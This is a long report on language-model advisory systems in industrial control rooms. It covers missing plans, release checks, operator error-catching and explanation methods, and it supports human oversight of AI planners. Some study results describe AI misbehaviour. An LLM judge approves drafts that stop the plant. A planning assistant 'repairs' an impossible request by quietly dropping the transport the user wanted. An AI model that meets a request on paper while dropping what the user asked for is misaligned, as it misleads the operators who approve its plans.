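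| No sequence of steps reaches the goal | The loop is leaking, and both the supply valve and the hand valve upstream of it have jammed open | The goal has to change, perhaps to shutting the equipment down |
| The search runs out of time | The planner is still comparing sequences when the tank is nearly empty | A workable plan may exist |
| The system is down | The computer has lost power | Nothing about the coolant |
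| A release check refuses every draft | The check requires two independent signs of a leak, and the tank has one sensor | A draft exists and may be correct |

An operator who sees only a blank panel can't tell which of these causes is responsible, or even whether the software is still computing a plan.

### Events that no procedure covers

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami cut off all electrical power to several reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The operators could no longer monitor or control the main cooling functions. Feary and Roth explain in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* that the prepared procedures did not apply. The operators had to work out the state of the reactors for themselves and improvise plans, such as using car batteries to power sensors and controllers.

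An advisory system would probably have been little help, because its library would have lacked a procedure for the event and the software needs electricity and live readings.

Feary and Roth want risk analysts to search deliberately for such situations, including several faults at once, lost or misleading sensors, and events the procedures don't cover. Designers could use the results to write more procedures, but Rasmussen and Goodstein argued in 1987 against relying on ever more complete prepared responses.

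They start from the fact that a designer cannot foresee every disturbance. The designer therefore sorts events into categories, such as small and large pipe breaks, and writes countermeasures for each. Real events vary more than the categories do, and the equipment available at the time depends on maintenance schedules and repair mistakes. Following the instructions exactly will sometimes be wrong, so operators have to adapt them. To do this safely, they need to know why the designer chose each step, but this knowledge seldom reaches the control room. Plant owners who ask their suppliers for it often find that it survives only in the minutes of old project meetings.

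Adding more prepared responses does not solve this problem, because the designer still has to guess the event in advance. Rasmussen and Goodstein warned that systems built on prepared responses risk "trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong answers in rare events", and that operators would lose confidence in them. They were referring to the symptom-based procedures that followed Three Mile Island and to proposals for computers that would look up advice for each pattern of alarms.

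They wanted the computer to analyze live data instead. It would test whether the sensors agree with one another, calculate mass and energy balances, and show where the plant departs from normal, without matching the event to a list. It would also show which combinations of working equipment could still provide a function such as cooling. The operator would choose the goal. In the cooling loop, such a program could compare the flow leaving the tank with the flow returning to it. Equal flows would suggest that the coolant was still there, whether or not anyone had written a procedure for a failed sensor.

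Rasmussen and Goodstein concede that their proposal would give operators the extra task of finding the right display, and that real systems will have to combine live analysis with prepared advice. They argue for live analysis but offer no experiment comparing it with prepared advice. Live analysis also needs live measurements, which the Fukushima operators did not have until they found the batteries. The argument is strongest when the plant is behaving strangely but most of the instruments still work.

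### Plans that do not exist or come too late

Sometimes the software correctly identifies a familiar event, but no action on its list will help. This happened in the simulated chemical plant when the condenser, which turns vapor from a distillation column back into liquid, failed. Vyas and Mercangöz used a program to select the single action that would keep the plant furthest from its safety limits over the next half hour. The candidates included starting a standby pump, reducing the throughput, releasing gas, switching on emergency cooling and changing the column's temperature targets. When none of them worked, the program escalated the problem, passing it on without proposing an intervention.

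A report that no plan exists applies only to the actions and the goal that the software considered. If the software searched only single actions, for example, two actions together might still work. An operator who knows of a valve that the software did not consider may also still find a plan.

A planner that stops early has established even less. Many planners use heuristics, rules of thumb that direct the search toward promising sequences. O'Halloran, Whittaker and Tudor (2025) caution in *Robust AI Planning* that such tools "might not even return an answer". The tools also need so much memory and processing power that engineers typically run them offline, which makes it hard to replan while conditions change. O'Halloran and colleagues propose building planners for one domain at a time and running them on dedicated hardware.

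Language models can be slow as well. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while their software computed each decision, so delays did not affect their results. In the fastest scenario, the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column fails, and the plant stops 6.9 minutes (414 seconds) later if nobody intervenes. One of their configurations, which used the small language model Mistral 7B and tested its drafts by simulation, took 405 seconds per decision on average. On a running plant, that would leave nine seconds to detect the fault, read the plan and act on it. Their quickest configuration with a release check took 20 seconds. In the slowest scenario, in which a pressure sensor reads low, the plant ran for more than three hours before it stopped, so even the slow configuration would have had ample time.

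A release check also adds parts that can break. One of the checks in the same study makes a second call to a language model, and the software treats a failed call as a refusal. A network fault could therefore block every plan, and the operator would see the same empty screen that appears after a series of bad drafts.

### What an empty screen costs

The long-run example sets the loss from a missing plan at 2 units. Part of that loss comes from waiting. An operator who expects a plan within a minute has a reason to put off working one out, and the fault keeps developing while they wait. If the plan never comes, the operator starts later than someone who had no advisory system.

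The operator also has to take over abruptly. In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, writes that current aircraft automation disengages without warning when things get difficult and leaves the pilot to handle the situation. Human pilots hand over control with set phrases such as "your airplane", so that someone is always flying. The crew of Air France flight 447 had no such handover when their autopilot disengaged. Advisory software never had the controls, so its failure is less drastic, but the operator still has to take over a partly solved problem at a bad moment.

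Relying on the system can also weaken the skill that the operator needs when it delivers no plan. Rasmussen and Goodstein observed that operators of automated plants do little or no manual control, and so cannot depend on a feel for the process. Advisory software could similarly weaken operators' skill in planning a response. If a crew faces four serious events a year and the system fails to deliver a plan in 5 percent of them, as in the long-run example, the crew would have to plan a response alone about once every five years.

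If lack of practice doubled the loss from a missing plan to 4 units, the average loss per event would rise from 0.63 to 0.73. That is still far below the 2 units per event assumed for an operator without the system. The loss of skill would matter more in a plant where plans were often missing, which can happen when the release check is strict.

In some events, doing nothing does little harm. In two of the 20 scenarios, the simulated chemical plant kept running without help from the agents because its ordinary controls and protective functions handled the fault.

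### How a release check works

A wrong intervention can be worse than none. In another scenario that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, the drum that holds condensed liquid from the column began to leak. With nobody intervening, the plant stopped after about 36 minutes. An agent without a release check lowered the drum's target level, which drew out even more liquid, and the plant stopped after about 13 minutes.

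A release check is meant to block drafts like this one. In the simulated plant, every draft first has to pass a basic test of form: the command must exist, the equipment must exist, and any new target must lie within the permitted range. Lowering the drum's target level can pass this test easily. Vyas and Mercangöz therefore compared five ways of handling a draft that had passed it:

- No further check. The software carries out the draft.
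- A language-model judge. A second call to the same model reads the draft along with the diagnosis and the plant data, and approves or refuses it against written criteria.
- Simulation. The software tries the draft for 30 simulated minutes on an exact copy of the plant, looking for one that restores normal operation.
- Rules. Fixed rules examine the evidence for the action, the hazard it addresses, the authority it requires and the procedure steps that should come before it.
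- Rules and simulation. The draft has to pass the rules and then a 30-minute projection.

When a check refuses a draft, the software returns the reason to the planning model, which can try again up to three times. After four refusals, the judge and both rule-based checks send no new command, and the plant's ordinary controls keep running. If no draft restores normal operation, the simulation check instead compares the drafts with doing nothing and uses the best one if it is an improvement.

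The rules require a draft to cite entries in a ledger that the software compiles from measurements, alarms and equipment states. The planning model's own diagnosis does not count as evidence. To change a control target, for example, the model must show that the control loop is in automatic mode and that the measurement has been verified. The rules allow emergency gas release only with evidence about pressure and a plan for recovering afterward.

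The projection that follows the rules uses a safety margin. For a variable with an upper limit, the margin is

m = (b − s) / (b − s₀)

where s is the projected value, s₀ is the normal value and b is the limit. The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. The software finds the smallest margin that any variable reaches during the 30 minutes. It refuses the draft if a variable crosses its limit, or if the smallest margin is more than 0.2 below what it would be with no action.

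For instance, column pressure is normally 1.0 bar, and the plant stops at 1.35 bar. Suppose pressure is the variable closest to its limit throughout and would peak at 1.14 bar with no action, giving a margin of 0.6. A draft that let it peak at 1.25 bar would have a margin of about 0.29, so the check would reject it even though the plant would not have stopped.

### Good plans refused and bad plans passed

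Vyas and Mercangöz ran every check on all 20 scenarios with four small language models. They tested GPT-5 nano twice, once making decisions as often as every five minutes while the fault lasted, and once only when a new event called for a decision. The other three models ran only in this event-driven version. The table gives the number of scenarios in which the plant stopped. Without any agent, it stopped in 18.

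| Release check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano, event-driven | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

None of the checks is best in every column. The choice of check made no difference for Mistral 7B, and the rules did slightly worse than no check for Qwen3 8B. Each figure comes from a single run of each scenario, so a gap of one or two stops could easily be luck.

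The judge worsened the results in two columns. With GPT-5 nano and repeated decisions, it approved some drafts that led to a plant stop and rejected others that could have helped. In one scenario, the valve that vents hydrogen from the reactor gradually lost capacity. The agent kept cutting the throughput and changing the pressure target, the judge approved, and the liquid in a downstream drum ran low. The plant stopped about four hours into the run, after the original fault had ended. Because the judge is the same model as the planner, it may well make the same errors.

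The simulation check would have rejected nearly every draft if it had required a full recovery. With GPT-5 nano and repeated decisions, it accepted the first draft as a full recovery in only 3 percent of decisions, and the plant depended on revised drafts and partial improvements. The rules more often rejected drafts for defects in the accompanying record, such as a missing procedure step or a reference to evidence that was not in the ledger. Such a defect may indicate a careless plan, but rejecting drafts for it may also block a sound plan that was poorly documented.

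Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, gained the most from the rules. Without the check, it proposed no intervention when a single pump failed, although a standby pump was available. With the rules in place, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The model may have acted because it had to fill in a structured record, in which case the check led it to produce plans as well as blocking some. Vyas and Mercangöz could not separate this effect from the other differences between the configurations.

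They also tested the rules directly with 20 inadmissible proposals, one per scenario, and the rules blocked 12. Of the blocked proposals, four tried to bypass a protective function, six asked for gas release or emergency cooling without the required evidence, and two skipped procedure steps. This was a demonstration on prepared cases. The study had no operators and did not measure how often any of the checks refuses a good plan or passes a bad one, which an engineer would need to know to decide whether a check is worthwhile.

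### A proposed standard for release

The rules come from *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a general method for judging the advice of industrial language models. Each proposed action arrives as a structured record of its evidence, the checks already made, the authority it needs and a way to reverse it. The method examines the record in seven tiers.

| Tier | What it examines | Effect |
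|---|---|---|
| T0 | Whether the record is complete and consistent with the plant's safety case | Pass or fail |
| T1 | Whether valid, current evidence supports the decision | Pass or fail |
| T2 | Whether the record addresses the hazard that matters | Pass or fail |
| T3 | Whether authority and procedure permit the action | Pass or fail |
| T4 | Whether the predicted physical consequences are acceptable | Pass or fail |
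| T5 | How useful the action is compared with others that passed | Ranking only |
| T6 | Whether a reviewer can reconstruct the judgment | Audit only |

An action that fails any tier from T0 to T4 gets no score, so strong evidence cannot make up for a missing permission. The method also keeps the diagnosis separate from the action, so a model can identify the right fault and still fail because it proposes something outside its authority.

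Misra and colleagues count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the authority is insufficient. In the cooling loop, a proposal to disconnect the level sensor should fail at T1, because a falling reading alone is not evidence that the sensor has failed. A proposal to verify the reading first could pass, giving the operator a useful instruction where a stricter design would show nothing. In one of the published test cases, set in a distillation column, the right answer is to escalate because the system lacks the authority to act.

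*ADMITBench* proposes a method and supplies software for it, with profiles of two plants, but it reports no results for any model. Misra and colleagues list such evaluations as future work. The same project produced both profiles, and a profile with a wrong limit or an incomplete procedure would produce misleading verdicts. The comparison of checks in the simulated chemical plant is the closest to a test of the method so far, and its results were mixed.

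### When a stricter check pays

The long-run example can show what a release check has to achieve. Suppose that a new check refuses half of the incorrect plans and 5 percent of the correct ones. These rates are invented, like the rest of the example. Every refusal leaves the operator with no plan, so the chance of no plan rises and the chance of an incorrect plan falls:

n = 0.05 + (0.5 × 0.04) + (0.05 × 0.91) = 0.1155

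w = 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02

If the catch rate stays at 0.75, the average loss is

L = (0.1155 × 2) + 0.02 × [(0.75 × 1) + (0.25 × 50)] = 0.231 + 0.265 ≈ 0.50

The check reduces the loss from 0.63 to about 0.50 because a delivered incorrect plan causes an average loss of 13.25 units, while a missing plan causes a loss of 2. Operators may not see the check as an improvement, because they now face an empty screen more than twice as often. About seven in ten of the new refusals block a correct plan, since correct plans are much more common than incorrect ones.

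With these numbers, the check could refuse up to about 12 percent of correct plans before it increased the average loss. The same check would also increase the average loss if a missing plan caused a loss of more than about 4 units, instead of 2.

The result also depends on which incorrect plans the check blocks. In the example, the system originally delivers four incorrect plans per 100 events, of which the operator catches three and accepts one. If the check blocks two of the three that the operator would have caught, the operator still accepts the fourth and also loses some correct plans, so the average loss rises to 0.74. If the check blocks the plan that the operator would have accepted and one of the others, the loss falls to 0.25. A check for missing steps may therefore do little for an operator who reads carefully enough to notice them. A check for errors that are hard to see from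 the control room, such as an action that slowly drains a drum in another part of the plant, would be more useful. Keeping the catch rate at 0.75 also assumes that operators do not become less careful once they know that a check exists.

### A deadline and a reason

The simplest remedy for waiting is a deadline, after which the screen shows that the system has no plan. The deadline has to leave the operator enough time to respond alone. If the cooling loop's level reading is 30 percentage points above the level that endangers the equipment and is falling by 2 points a minute, the operator has 15 minutes. If finding the procedure and closing the valves by hand takes seven minutes, the message has to appear within eight. This estimate holds only if the reading is accurate and keeps falling at the same rate. Vyas and Mercangöz calculate the time to a limit in the same way, and they warn that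 the figure is a short-term indicator, not a validated prediction.

It may be better to give up earlier. In the long-run example without the new check, delivered plans have an average loss of about 0.56 because a few are incorrect. That is about 1.44 units less than the loss from getting no plan. If each minute of waiting adds 0.25 units of loss, waiting another minute is worthwhile only when the chance of a plan arriving in that minute is above about 17 percent.

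The message should also say why there is no plan. When a planning problem has no solution, some programs can identify a small set of requirements that cannot all be met. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from telecommunications, in which a program cannot find a new route through a network because of a limit on the number of links in the route. A helpful explanation names the conflicting requirements and suggests relaxing one, such as the limit on links. For the leaking loop with jammed valves, the message might read, "Cannot isolate the loop: both valves on the supply line are stuck open." The operator could then protect the equipment instead of trying to save the loop.

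Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff (2026), in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, built a planning assistant for a modular production line in their laboratory. Its planner works from machine-readable descriptions of what each machine can do. If a request is impossible, the planner returns the conflicting requirements, and a language model explains them in ordinary language and proposes a change to the descriptions that would resolve the conflict. The software makes the change only after the user approves it, and then plans again.

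Vieira da Silva and colleagues gave the assistant four impossible requests, running each five times. For three of them, the assistant explained the conflict and proposed a suitable repair. The fourth contained two conflicts. It asked for a depth of 2 millimeters when the drilling module accepted only 5 to 10, and it named a station that did not match the one available. In two of the five runs, the assistant proposed making the part's destination the same as its starting point, station 3, although the conveyor could have taken it to station 7. This repair removed the contradiction and the planner produced a valid plan, but the plan no longer included the transport the user had wanted.

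The assistant also resolved all five cases in which planning had to adapt to an obstacle. In one, a user reported a defective conveyor, and the software removed it from the descriptions and found a plan with other equipment. A case counted as a success if the software applied the repair and then found a plan, so a plan that left out the transport could have counted. An operator asked to approve a repair therefore needs to see how the resulting plan differs from the original request.

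In a control room, the assistant would also have to distinguish repairs that make the description of the plant more accurate from those that only make a plan possible on paper. Removing a broken conveyor from the description corrects it, whereas relaxing a pressure limit does not make the pipe any stronger.

### Partial plans and holding actions

The system can sometimes offer part of a plan. For the leaking drum, the simulation check found no draft that would restore normal operation, but it selected one that reduced the throughput and the amount of liquid drawn from the drum. The plant was still running when the leak ended. This success was partly due to the design of the test, in which every fault disappears on a schedule. A real leak continues until someone repairs it, so the partial plan would have had to keep the plant running until then.

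A partial plan should also end at a point where the operator can safely stop. The isolation procedure for the cooling loop begins with stopping the pump. An operator who did this and then waited for the remaining steps would lose cooling while the leak continued. Software that offers only the first half of a procedure should show what condition the plant will be in after those steps and how long it can safely stay that way.

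A holding action may be the most useful thing to show in place of a plan. This is a short response that engineers have approved in advance to keep the plant stable while people work out what is wrong. Aviation already has one for the loss of airspeed readings that flight 447 faced. Rushby notes that there was no truly safe way to fly without the readings, but that pilots learn to hold the aircraft's pitch and thrust steady, and he suggests that the automation could have done the same. For the cooling loop, a holding action might be to reduce the equipment's heat output and keep the pump running, which is reasonable whether the loop is leaking or the sensor has failed.

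Holding actions fit the priorities Rasmussen and Goodstein recommend for major disturbances. The operator should first decide whether to move the plant to a safer state, such as standby or shutdown, then consider how to reroute its functions through working equipment, and only then look for the root cause. A system that has failed to find the cause can still help with the first decision. The six-agent workflow described earlier likewise has a fallback for when its attempts run out.

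A good holding action also allows a stricter release check. If it halves the loss from a missing plan, from 2 units to 1, the average loss with the check from the long-run example falls from about 0.50 to 0.38. The check could then refuse as many as 27 percent of correct plans before it did more harm than good, compared with 12 percent before. Engineers who want a strict check therefore have good reason to prepare the holding action first.

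Holding actions have limits too. In a case like the condenser failure, a controlled shutdown may be the best that anyone can do. Rushby warns that designers must not use automatic holding actions as an excuse for automation that disengages too easily, and that these actions must not switch on when nothing is wrong.

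## When the operator catches an incorrect plan

When an incorrect plan passes the release check, the operator is the last person who can stop it. In the cooling-loop example, the system recommends taking the level sensor out of service, and the operator refuses because a colleague has mentioned a wet floor beside the pump. The operator catches the error without being better at planning than the software, because they learn in time about a fact the software lacks.

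### What catching requires

The wet floor was useful evidence because it didn't depend on the level sensor. An operator who checks the plan by looking up the level on another screen sees the same signal the software used, and will probably agree with the software whether it is right or wrong. A good check needs a source that doesn't share the plan's error, such as a second instrument or a report from someone at the equipment.

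The operator's own judgment can be such a source if they form it before they see the plan. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares giving people an AI's advice with combining human and machine judgments made separately, and favors the latter. In a control room, the operator might have to enter "leak" or "sensor" before the recommendation appears. This takes time that an operator may not have during a fast fault.

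The operator also has to see the plan's goal and its assumptions. "Disconnect the sensor; keep the pump running" looks harmless by itself. If the screen adds "assumes that the coolant level is steady", the wet floor directly contradicts the plan. GridOptions, a tool in the control room of the Dutch and German electricity grid company TenneT, partly does this. According to *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), it shows evidence for and against several ways of preventing an overload instead of making a single fixed recommendation.

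How much an operator can check depends on the time available. Koster and colleagues listened to TenneT's operators think aloud during two sessions in the control room. A day ahead, differing weather forecasts make it unclear where the grid will be overloaded, but the operator has hours to question a plan. Just after a line fails, the problem is clear, but the operator has only minutes. An explanation that helps a day ahead may be far too long for someone dealing with a failed line.

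### Errors an operator can notice

A plan may rest on a false premise, for example that a working sensor has failed. As the cooling loop showed, the operator won't discover this by reading the steps more carefully.

Other errors are in the steps. A plan may miss a precondition, for example if it calls for closing the supply valve while the pump is still running. It may also include a forbidden step, which would work but breaks a rule, such as restarting a pump that a maintenance crew has locked out.

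The predicted result may also be implausible. Suppose the plan is to isolate the cooling loop, and the predicted result is that the equipment will stay at its normal temperature for the next hour. An experienced operator knows that equipment without cooling heats up, and can reject the plan before working out which input was wrong.

Software can find some of these errors without help. *RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a planning aid for a fire chief that checks a draft plan and flags any step whose preconditions do not hold. Like the automatic checks described earlier, it is likely to miss a false premise in its own description of the situation. It therefore makes sense to let the software check the order of the steps and to direct the operator's attention to premises and predicted results.

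### What a caught plan costs

The long-run example puts the loss from a caught plan at 1 unit, most of which is time. Some of the best recent measurements of checking time come from students rather than plant operators. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) asked 142 students to choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. Software recommended a vehicle on half the missions and was right 82.5 percent of the time. Two of the three groups of students also saw graphs of the software's calculations, which they could compare with the figures on a map.

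Correct decisions took an average of 14.2 seconds without the graphs and 17.8 seconds with them. Most of the delay came from the simpler graphs, which showed only the final scores. Decisions took 19.9 seconds with those, and 15.7 seconds with the more detailed graphs, which also showed how the software had reached each score. Students also rated their workload lower with the detailed graphs, at 52.9 out of 100 against 59.3. Gegoff and colleagues credit the simple symbols in the detailed version. Readers who see only a final score may also have to redo the calculation.

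Recommendations raised the share of correct choices from 85 to 89 percent. However, students correctly judged whether the software's information was accurate 93 percent of the time with recommendations, compared with 94 percent without. The difference is small, but it suggests that people examine the evidence a little less closely once they have an answer.

An operator has to check correct plans as well as incorrect ones. In the long-run example, the system delivers a plan in 95 events out of 100, and only four of those plans are incorrect. Suppose careful checking raises the catch rate from 0.50 to 0.75. The loss from an accepted incorrect plan is 49 units greater than the loss from a caught one, so checking reduces the average loss by 0.04 × 0.25 × 49 = 0.49 units per event. Checking is worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than about 0.52 units per delivered plan, which is roughly a quarter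 of the loss from having no plan.

The delay can matter more than the effort. In the earlier cooling loop calculation, the coolant would reach a dangerous level in 15 minutes, and isolating the loop by hand would take seven. If the incorrect plan appears after five minutes, the operator has three minutes to read it, reject it and start closing valves. An operator who takes four minutes to find the flaw would finish isolating the loop a minute too late and may lose the equipment.

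Catching an error can also make an operator trust the next plan less, even if that plan is correct. Gegoff and colleagues note that people tend to reject good advice from an unreliable system, and that showing them the reasons for the advice can reduce this tendency. An operator who knows that a faulty pressure sensor caused the incorrect plan can distrust other plans that depend on that sensor and still use the rest.

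### Catching errors and rejecting good plans

An operator could catch every incorrect plan by rejecting every plan, so the catch rate d means little without f, the share of correct plans that the operator rejects. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, uses both rates to separate an operator's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well the operator can tell incorrect plans from correct ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of an error they need before rejecting a plan. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who supervise AI.

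The simplest version supposes that each plan gives the operator some impression of being wrong. The strength of this impression varies from plan to plan along a bell curve. Incorrect plans give a stronger impression on average, but the two curves overlap. The operator rejects any plan whose impression is above a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centers of the curves, measured in standard deviations:

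sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a share into a number of standard deviations. For d = 0.75 and f = 0.10, sensitivity is 0.674 − (−1.282), or about 1.96.

Suppose a long run of good plans makes the operator more willing to accept plans, so f falls to 0.02. If sensitivity stays the same, z(d) is 1.956 − 2.054 = −0.098, and d falls to about 0.46. The operator is as good as before at telling correct plans from incorrect ones, but now accepts more than half of the incorrect ones. A manager who saw only that operators were accepting more plans might take this as a sign of success.

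Rejecting correct plans adds (1 − n − w)fR to the loss, where R is the loss from each such rejection. Suppose R is 2 units, the same as the loss from a missing plan. The table compares four hypothetical operators.

| Operator | Catch rate d | Correct plans rejected f | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75% | 10% | 0.81 |
| More willing to accept | 46% | 2% | 1.23 |
| More suspicious | 87% | 20% | 0.76 |
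| Better at telling plans apart (sensitivity 2.5) | 89% | 10% | 0.54 |

More suspicion lowers the average loss a little at first, but the loss rises above its starting level once the operator rejects more than about 28 percent of correct plans. Better sensitivity helps much more. Even at the starting point, most rejections are mistaken. In 100 events, the operator rejects about nine correct plans and three incorrect ones.

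How readily an operator should reject plans depends on how often the plans are incorrect and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The model in *Beyond AI advice* measures only accuracy, so it counts all mistakes the same. In that model, a neutral criterion is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and the person should accept more advice when the AI is more accurate. In the long-run example, correct plans are about 23 times as common as incorrect ones, which favors accepting, but accepting an incorrect plan instead of catching it does about 25 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, which favors rejecting. These effects nearly cancel, so the best criterion is close to neutral, and the operator rejects about 17 percent of correct plans. At a plant with less at stake, the operator should be more trusting.

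Warnings and training may change only the criterion. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make human overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cautions that measures against this bias can lead people to discount sound advice, and that the law may give providers an incentive to encourage such overcorrection. Whether overcorrection is bad depends on its consequences, as the table shows, but a warning alone gives the operator no new way to tell a leak from a failed sensor.

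A more detailed display can have the opposite effect. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) gave 73 students a similar vehicle task with an adviser that was right 80 percent of the time. Students accepted 92 percent of its correct recommendations with a detailed display of its reasoning and 88 percent with a plainer one. The detailed display made them more inclined to agree, but no better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. An operator with exactly the average scores would have caught about 72 percent of the wrong recommendations with the plain display and 67 percent with the detailed one, although the measured drop in correct rejections could have been due to chance.

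When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their studies of this task, the detailed display did improve accuracy, and it also reduced workload and decision time. A separate experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found no such improvement from information about the adviser's confidence. The display has to give people information they can check, and a confidence figure gives them very little to check.

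The form of the advice may matter too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement rates can hide a change in criterion. It reports that recommendations shifted the criterion, while hypothesis-driven support, which gives people evidence about possible answers without recommending one, left it about where it is without AI.

These experiments also show why operators shouldn't reject a plan at the first flaw. In both vehicle tasks, the software sometimes made a calculation error too small to change which vehicle was best. Students had to notice the error and still follow the recommendation. Similarly, a wrong pump number in the explanation might be a typing mistake in a good plan, but it might also be the only visible sign that the plan is bad.

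### "Why this plan and not that one?"

People who doubt a plan usually have an alternative in mind. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) describes explanations that let users explore such alternatives. The user picks a step in the plan, and the software lists the other actions possible at that point. The user chooses one, the software plans again with that action included, and the user compares the two plans.

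In Borgo and colleagues' example, two trucks deliver two packages to different places, and the plan takes 62 units of time. The user wants to keep one truck in reserve and asks why the second package couldn't go in the first truck. When the software plans again from the beginning, it only swaps the packages and still uses both trucks. When it plans from the moment after the user's suggested action, it finds a one-truck plan that takes 104 units, so the user learns that keeping a truck in reserve would add 42 units of time. The first attempt fails because the user's question depends on the other package already being in the truck, and Borgo and colleagues say that identifying which part of the context matters is still a hard problem.

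*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends this approach to systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change, such as closing a valve while a tank drains. Users can ask what would happen if an action occurred later, earlier or not at all. When the planner finds no alternative, a separate analysis can sometimes prove, within set bounds, that none exists.

In a control room, the main weakness of this type of explanation is that the alternative plan rests on the same premises as the original. If an operator asks, "Why disconnect the sensor instead of isolating the loop?", the software's answer is based on the sensor having failed, so it predicts that isolation would stop the cooling for no reason. The comparison is fair given that assumption, but it makes the incorrect plan look better. This type of explanation is good for exposing a poor choice between actions,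 but the operator has to see the premise itself to find out that it is false.

### Showing where two models differ

Another approach, called model reconciliation, is to explain a plan by the differences between the software's model of the situation and the operator's. For the cooling loop, the explanation could be "The plan treats the level sensor as failed, but you may be treating it as working." The operator can then say which is right.

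Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the idea with a simulated search-and-rescue robot. The robot had an up-to-date map of a damaged building, while its human commander had an old one. The software could explain a plan by listing every difference between the maps, only those that affected the plan's steps, or the smallest set the commander needed to correct on the old map for the plan to be the best one.

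In the first study, 22 people played the robot and each explained 12 plans. The 12 people with no limit on length mostly listed every difference. Most explanations from the ten who had to be brief used the smallest sufficient set of differences.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was the best available or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly gave the right answer. People asked for one about a third of the time even when the route was already the best one on their own map.

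The study can't show how often operators catch an incorrect plan, because none of its routes was impossible. Chakraborti and colleagues had told participants that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible route. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, which was reasonable because it never gave them an impossible plan. The robot's map was also always the correct one, whereas in the cooling loop the error is in the software's model.

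Software can avoid some explanations by choosing a plan that the person already expects, but that plan may be worse. The robot's best routes scored 5.5 on average, where lower is better, and required explaining an average of 2.5 map differences. Routes that looked best on the commander's outdated map needed no explanation but scored 16.

RADAR, the fire chief's planning aid, allows for errors in both its own model and the chief's. In one example, its model requires the chief to alert a fire station before sending large engines and before sending rescuers. The chief's model has neither rule. When the software explains the difference, the chief accepts the rule about rescuers, rejects the one about engines, and gets a new plan that follows the chief's decision.

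Grover and colleagues couldn't recruit enough fire chiefs for an experiment, so they tested a similar system that helps students plan a degree. Its two main functions are validation, which identifies the unmet condition, and suggestions, which complete a partial plan. The researchers assigned 56 students to four versions of the system, with neither function, validation only, suggestions only, or both. Each student had 20 minutes for each of two plans. Students with both functions finished significantly faster than those with neither, but having only one of the functions made no significant difference.

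The students asked for suggestions about four times per plan and then deleted many of the suggested courses, probably because the software didn't know their preferences. They rarely opened the explanations, averaging 0.14 times in one version and 0.91 times in the other. In their comments, students tended to prefer validation because it pointed to a specific error when they were stuck.

The more recent vehicle experiments found a similar reluctance. Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose the detailed display without penalty, but the students chose it on 39 percent of missions in one experiment and 43 percent in another. About a fifth never chose it. A control-room display should therefore show the main premise beside the plan from the start, so that a busy operator does not have to request it.

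None of these studies tested whether trained operators would accept an incorrect emergency plan. Koster and colleagues worked with real grid operators to design a system but have not yet tested it in a trial.

### After a rejection

When an operator rejects a plan, the software needs to record the reason, which a single "reject" button can't capture. The operator may have found a false premise, a step that nobody can carry out, a forbidden step or an unacceptable result, or may have run out of time to check. During an emergency, one tap on a short list of reasons should be enough, and the operator can add the details later.

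If a plan is incorrect because of a false premise, the software should withdraw the premise and everything it inferred from it. When the operator of the cooling loop reports the wet floor, the software should stop assuming that the sensor has failed and the coolant level is steady, and repeat the diagnosis. If it only deletes the rejected plan, it may next suggest silencing the low-level alarm and keeping the pump running, which still assumes that there is no leak.

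Borgo and colleagues had a related problem with their planner. After a user inserted an action, the software's quickest way to reach the goal could be to undo that action and return to the original plan, so they had to forbid this explicitly. An advisory system needs a similar rule. Before ranking new plans, it must discard any that rely on premises or steps the operator has already rejected.

Operators can also be wrong, so the software shouldn't treat a rejection as proof that the plan was incorrect. At the starting point in the long-run example, three out of four rejected plans are correct. A wet floor makes a leak more likely, but the water might have come from a cleaner's bucket. The software should mark the sensor's condition as disputed and show the dispute if a later plan depends on that sensor. If the operator rejected the plan for lack of time, the software shouldn't change its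 description of the plant.

The operator may also want to correct a plan without starting again. In the design by Koster and colleagues, a grid operator can set one part of a plan, such as the arrangement of a substation, and have the software work out the rest. After a sudden failure, the operator can restrict the calculation to one region and require an answer within five minutes. For the cooling loop, the operator might require that the level sensor stay connected and ask what other plans are possible.

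Operators' recorded reasons for rejecting a plan are still useful after the event. If operators on three different shifts reject the isolation plan because the supply valve isn't in the location given in the procedure, someone needs to correct the procedure.

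## When the operator accepts an incorrect plan

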